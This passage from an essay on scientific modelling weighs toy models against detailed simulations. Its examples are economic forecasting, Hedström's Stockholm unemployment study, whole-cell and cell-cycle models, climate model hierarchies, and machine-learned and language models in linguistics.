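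Farmer (2025) presents this model alongside a toy model of leverage cycles, the booms and busts that borrowing can cause. A few lines of arithmetic show the basic mechanism. Suppose a fund has 100 of its own money and 400 of borrowed money, and its lenders won't let its assets exceed five times its own money. If its assets fall by 5 per cent, from 500 to 475, the fund has only 75 of its own money left and can hold only 375 in assets. It must sell 100, which pushes prices down further. The toy model explains why borrowing makes a market fragile, but a central bank can't use it to choose between two rules for Washington.

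Detailed models can also forecast. In 2020, Anton Pichler and colleagues used one to predict how far the British economy would shrink in the second quarter, and came closer than most public and private institutions. The forecast is especially good evidence because they made it before the official figures came out.

Sebastian Poledna and colleagues simulated the Austrian economy with one agent for each real person or firm. They tested the simulation's forecasts against those of two standard kinds of model. Vector autoregression extrapolates statistically from the past values of several quantities. In the other kind, which central banks use, households and firms plan optimally and random shocks disturb the economy. According to Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, the simulation could compete with both.

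That is an achievement for a young method, but vector autoregression contains no people or firms. If it forecasts about as well as a simulation of millions of Austrians, the simulation's accuracy is weak evidence that its mechanisms are right and that real Austrians behave like the simulated ones.

Building a detailed model also exposes gaps in the data. For a simulation of half a million people in the New York area, researchers needed to know what different households spend. The consumption survey did not match the national accounts, partly because it left out imputed rent, the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona say that modellers often write more code to reconcile their data than to run the model.

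They call their chapter a manifesto and chose its examples as success stories, some from their own work. The examples show that detailed economic models sometimes forecast well, but not how often such models fail.

### Unemployment in Stockholm

The sociologist Peter Hedström thinks sociologists should move from toy models towards models based on measured data. In *Explaining Social Change* (2006), he argues that showing how a mechanism could produce a pattern doesn't establish that it did. In his own work, he replaces invented numbers with measured ones.

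Hedström began with a toy model in which 2,500 agents on a grid each have or lack a desire and a belief, and act only if they have both. An agent changes its desire or belief if most of its four neighbours differ from it. At first 40 per cent have the desire and 40 per cent the belief, so about 16 per cent act. After 40 rounds the desires and beliefs have each formed clusters, and only about 5 per cent of agents act, where the two kinds of cluster overlap. But if a fifth of the agents are wishful thinkers, who come to believe whatever suits their desires, 10 per cent act, so a psychological detail that Hedström had not measured doubles the result.

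For the next version he turned to unemployment. His data covered everyone aged 20 to 24 who had lived in the Stockholm area between 1993 and 1999. Of these, 87,924 had been unemployed at some point. If U is the share of a person's young neighbours who are out of work, he estimated that

log-odds of leaving unemployment in a given week = −2.085 − 4.086U.

The weekly chance of leaving unemployment is about 9.2 per cent where 5 per cent of the neighbours are unemployed, and about 4.3 per cent where 25 per cent are. But people with similar schooling and backgrounds tend to live near each other, which can look like influence. When Hedström allowed for education, age, job vacancies and other factors, the coefficient for the neighbours' apparent influence fell by about half, from 4.086 to 2.087.

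He then ran the grid model with these estimates, again using 2,500 agents. With the first estimate, an agent that differs from all four neighbours has an 11 per cent chance of switching in each round, while one that matches all four has a 0.2 per cent chance. Clusters begin to form within five rounds. With the second estimate, the clusters are weaker and look different. The measurements therefore supported the mechanism but indicated a much weaker effect.

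Hedström and his colleague Yvonne Åberg also simulated Stockholm with its actual districts and residents. Shalizi (2008), in *Notes on Hedström and Åberg*, reports a correlation of about 0.8 between the predicted and real unemployment levels, which means the predictions account for about 64 per cent of the variation. Some of that success must come from knowing who lives where, so measuring what the influence of neighbours adds requires a comparison with the same simulation without that influence.

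Shalizi thinks the work is good but points out several weaknesses. The data didn't record friendships, so Hedström and Åberg used neighbours as a substitute for friends. People in the same district may also be alike in ways that nobody measured. And unemployed friends could make unemployment less embarrassing, make the search for work look hopeless, or have fewer job tips to share. Hedström and Åberg couldn't separate these three effects with their data, so they combined them into one number.

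A simple model can isolate a single mechanism. In *Social interactions and unemployment*, Hedström, Kolm and Åberg (2003) assumed that the psychological burden of unemployment depends on how common it is, and found that the same economy could then settle at more than one level of unemployment. The Stockholm simulation is far more realistic, but its single number can't show how much of the effect comes from embarrassment.

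### A whole cell and its clock

Biologists have built more comprehensive simulations than sociologists have. In 2012 Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues published a simulation of a whole cell of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes. In 2026 Zane Thornburg and colleagues published one of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium with a genome that researchers had cut down to little more than it needs to live. Both simulations follow individual kinds of molecules through a complete cell cycle as the cell feeds, copies its DNA and grows. The later one also tracks where things are inside the cell.

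In *Simulating is not always understanding*, Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026) call detailed cell simulations substantial technical achievements. To build one, biologists have to put a number on every process, so they discover which numbers are missing and which laboratories' results contradict each other. They can also simulate deleting genes in combinations that would be hard to try in a dish. But Gelens and colleagues argue that a simulation can describe and predict what a cell does without showing why.

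For a model to explain a behaviour, Gelens and colleagues require enough data to pin down its free parameters and an understanding of how those parameters produce the behaviour. Both requirements are hard for the whole-cell models to meet. Their builders borrowed many parameters from related organisms or from experiments under other conditions. The models also have thousands of uncertain parameters, and each run takes too much computation for anyone to explore them thoroughly. Gelens and colleagues argue that biologists have done too little of this analysis, not that such models can never explain anything.

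Biologists have already learned something about mechanisms from the 2012 model. In 2013 members of the same team compared its growth rates with those of real bacteria that each lacked one gene. Where the two disagreed, the researchers inferred new values for the speeds of particular reactions, and experiments then supported those values. A toy model has no term for those reactions, so its errors could not have led to these corrections. But correcting the speed of a reaction falls far short of explaining why the cell divides when it does.

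An enormous model can still be easy to study if it has few parameters, so Bonini's paradox applies more to adding parameters than to adding parts. Biologists simulate hundreds of thousands of protein filaments, and the tiny motors that pull on them, as they form rings and spindles. A handful of rules governs all the filaments, and experimenters can often measure the few parameters on single molecules. Some models of tissue need only three or four parameters for all the cells. In a common version, the tissue behaves like a solid when each cell's preferred perimeter is less than about 3.81 times the square root of its area, and flows when it is more. (The ratio is 3.54 for a circle and 4 for a square.)

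Gelens and colleagues use the clock that makes frog embryo cells divide to show the effect of extra parameters. The cell steadily makes a protein called cyclin B, which activates an enzyme, Cdk1. When Cdk1 becomes active enough, a switch flips, and the cell starts to divide and destroy its cyclin. The switch flips back only when much of the cyclin has gone. Because the two flips have different thresholds, the cyclin level can keep rising and falling, whereas if they shared one threshold, it could settle there.

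The detailed version of the model has five changing quantities and 13 free parameters, and includes the reactions among three other molecules (Greatwall, ENSA and PP2A) that create the switch. The reduced version replaces those reactions with a single S-shaped curve, which experimenters have measured directly, and has only two changing quantities and three free parameters. Both versions produce almost the same oscillations.

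Extra parameters make it harder to work out their values from data, as some simplified arithmetic shows. Suppose cyclin must rise by 30 units to flip the switch and fall by 30 to reset it. If it rises and falls at 1.5 units a minute, the cycle takes 20 + 20 = 40 minutes. But if the gap between the two thresholds were 60 units and cyclin changed at 3 units a minute, the cycle would also take 40 minutes. The period alone can't distinguish these two cases. Measuring the gap as 30 units rules out the second. The two rates can still compensate for each other, since rising at 1 unit a minute and falling at 3 also takes 40 minutes, but far fewer combinations fit.

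Gelens and colleagues looked for rates of making and destroying cyclin that gave a period of 39 to 41 minutes. They tried 5,000 random settings of the internal reactions in the detailed model and found that a broad range of rates worked. The range was much narrower in the reduced model. This advantage comes from having measured the switch rather than from the model's simplicity, because more measurements could constrain the detailed model too.

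The reduced model shows that the clock needs only a supply of cyclin, a way to destroy it and a switch with two thresholds. But it can't explain where the thresholds come from, and because it leaves out Greatwall, it can't predict what a drug that blocks Greatwall would do. The detailed model can address both questions, but it makes it harder to see how little of the chemistry matters to the rhythm.

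### Climate models of every size

Comparing the two clocks is a small example of using a *model hierarchy*, a set of models of the same target with different amounts of detail. Levins had proposed something similar, since he thought a satisfactory theory was usually a cluster of models, some of them nested so that one model explains a number assumed in the next. *Forty years of 'the strategy'* reads his whole essay as a justification for using several idealised models together.

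Climate scientists have developed this practice over many decades. Their simplest model treats the Earth as a single point. Averaged over the globe, about 340 watts of sunlight reach each square metre, and the Earth reflects 30 per cent. It must radiate the remaining 238 watts back to space, and the law of thermal radiation gives the temperature at which it does so:

238 = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × T⁴, so T ≈ 255 kelvin, or −18 °C.

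Earth's real average surface temperature is about 15 °C. The model gives this temperature if we add a thin layer of air that absorbs 78 per cent of the heat leaving the ground and sends half of that back down. But the 78 per cent was chosen to fit the temperature. Many mixtures of gases and clouds could produce it, and we need a more detailed model to find out which one does. Levins noted that we can't work backwards from such summary numbers to their causes.

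The simple model is still useful for estimating how much the Earth would warm if the amount of carbon dioxide doubled. Doubling it reduces the heat escaping to space by nearly 4 watts per square metre, and each degree of warming restores about 3.2 watts. If nothing else changes, the Earth therefore warms by about 1.2 °C.

In 1967, Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald used a model of a single column of air, with many layers and rising currents. When they kept the amount of water vapour fixed, doubling the carbon dioxide warmed the surface by about 1.3 °C, close to the simplest estimate. When they let warmer air hold more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, the warming was about 2.4 °C. Because they had changed only one thing, they could attribute the difference to water vapour.

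In 1975 Manabe and Wetherald used a three-dimensional model with winds and snow, and their estimate of the average warming from doubled carbon dioxide rose to about 2.9 °C. The high latitudes warmed most, partly because retreating snow exposed darker ground. Their earlier column model could not have shown this because it had no latitudes, but it made it easier to separate the effect of water vapour from the effects of snow and wind.

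Adding more detail to climate models has had mixed results. People planning for floods or droughts in one region need large simulations, because a model that treats the Earth as a single point can't represent regions. But the large models of about 2020 gave estimates from 1.8 to 5.6 °C for the warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide, mainly because they treat clouds differently. That range is wider than the 1.5 to 4.5 °C an American panel estimated in 1979. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4 °C by combining several kinds of evidence, including measured warming and ancient climates, rather than relying on the spread of the models.

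Researchers often simplify large climate models to find out why they disagree. They may run each one for an imaginary planet covered entirely by ocean. If two models still disagree about clouds, then mountains, forests and ice sheets can't be the only cause. The climate scientist Isaac Held argued in 2005 that biologists are lucky that evolution produced simpler relatives of humans for them to study, such as bacteria, fruit flies and mice, while climate scientists have to build their own simpler systems.

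### Machine-learned models

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that machine-learned models raise the same puzzle as toy models, because they can be useful without resembling their targets. Unlike toy models, they may have billions of parameters, all fitted to data, and nobody has to propose a mechanism first. But they also contain idealisations. Some networks treat their inputs as independent when they are not, and a well-known system for recognising skin cancer works from shrunken photographs.

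When such a model doesn't help us understand something, Sullivan suggests looking for an idealisation that has failed instead of blaming the lack of resemblance. Shrinking the photograph is harmless if the signs of cancer are still visible. But doctors often put a ruler beside a suspicious mole, and a network that has learned to detect rulers may predict well without helping us understand cancer. Her proposal is sensible, but she leaves open how to tell in general when an idealisation has failed.

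Some linguists argue that children could not learn grammar from what they hear without innate knowledge specific to language. In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) point out that this is a claim about what is impossible. A language model that learned grammar without such knowledge would count against the claim, even if the model worked nothing like a brain. They therefore think language models can give how-possibly explanations.

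The evidence so far is mixed. In one set of tests, many models handled some subtle constructions poorly, and they often learned patterns found in no human language more readily than natural ones. In another, models judged sentences in a way that reflected the sentences' grammatical structure. Quantity is also a problem, since a child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13, and most language models train on thousands of times more. Researchers in the BabyLM Challenge trained models on 100 million words or fewer and still got good results on grammar tests. However, many of the best models went through the same text hundreds of times or more, and reading 100 million words 500 times amounts to 50 billion words of practice.

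To explain how people use language, a model would also have to make the mistakes people make and have an internal organisation similar to theirs. Suzuki and Sugawara argue that current models don't meet this standard. For example, the models underestimate how much readers struggle with sentences like "The horse raced past the barn fell." Some researchers have used language models to predict brain activity, but others reanalysed the same scans and found that sentence length and the position of each word accounted for much of the models' success.

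### Deciding what to add

Adding a single parameter to a toy model can be enough to change its outcome. Jansson (2026), in *Modelling cultural evolution*, imagines tourists choosing among five restaurants by copying other guests. If the chance of picking a restaurant is proportional to its number of guests plus one, some become busier than others, but the favourite changes during the evening. Jansson then raises each of these sums to a power. With 19 guests in one restaurant and 9 in another, a newcomer choosing between the two picks the busier one 67 per cent of the time if the power is 1, and 80 per cent if it is 2. With a power above 1, one restaurant can come to dominate, even though no guest knows anything about the food.

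More realistic assumptions can also make a model worse. Pop charts have a few huge successes that are hard to predict, and a model in which people copy each other at random produces this pattern. Jansson says adding informed choices based on quality worsens the model's predictions. The evidence includes a 2006 experiment in which listeners chose among unfamiliar songs. When they couldn't see what others had chosen, success was spread more evenly and was easier to predict. But in the same experiment, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. A model that leaves out quality therefore describes the overall pattern better, but is less accurate for the best and worst songs.

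Detailed data can help to distinguish between mechanisms that produce similar overall patterns. In *Empirically Estimating an Agent-Based Model of School Choice on Household-Level Register Data*, Dignum, Boterman and colleagues (2025) studied how families' choices segregate schools. They fitted their model to data on individual households and found that rules of thumb described the families' choices better than rational calculation did.

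Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona recommend testing each assumption in a model and dropping complicated ones that don't improve its results, such as its forecasts. Gelens and colleagues would ask at each step whether a simpler model shows the same behaviour and, if so, what the extra detail contributes. The two tests can give different results. For example, including the possibility of bank runs may add nothing to a model's forecasts in calm years but be essential for understanding a crisis.
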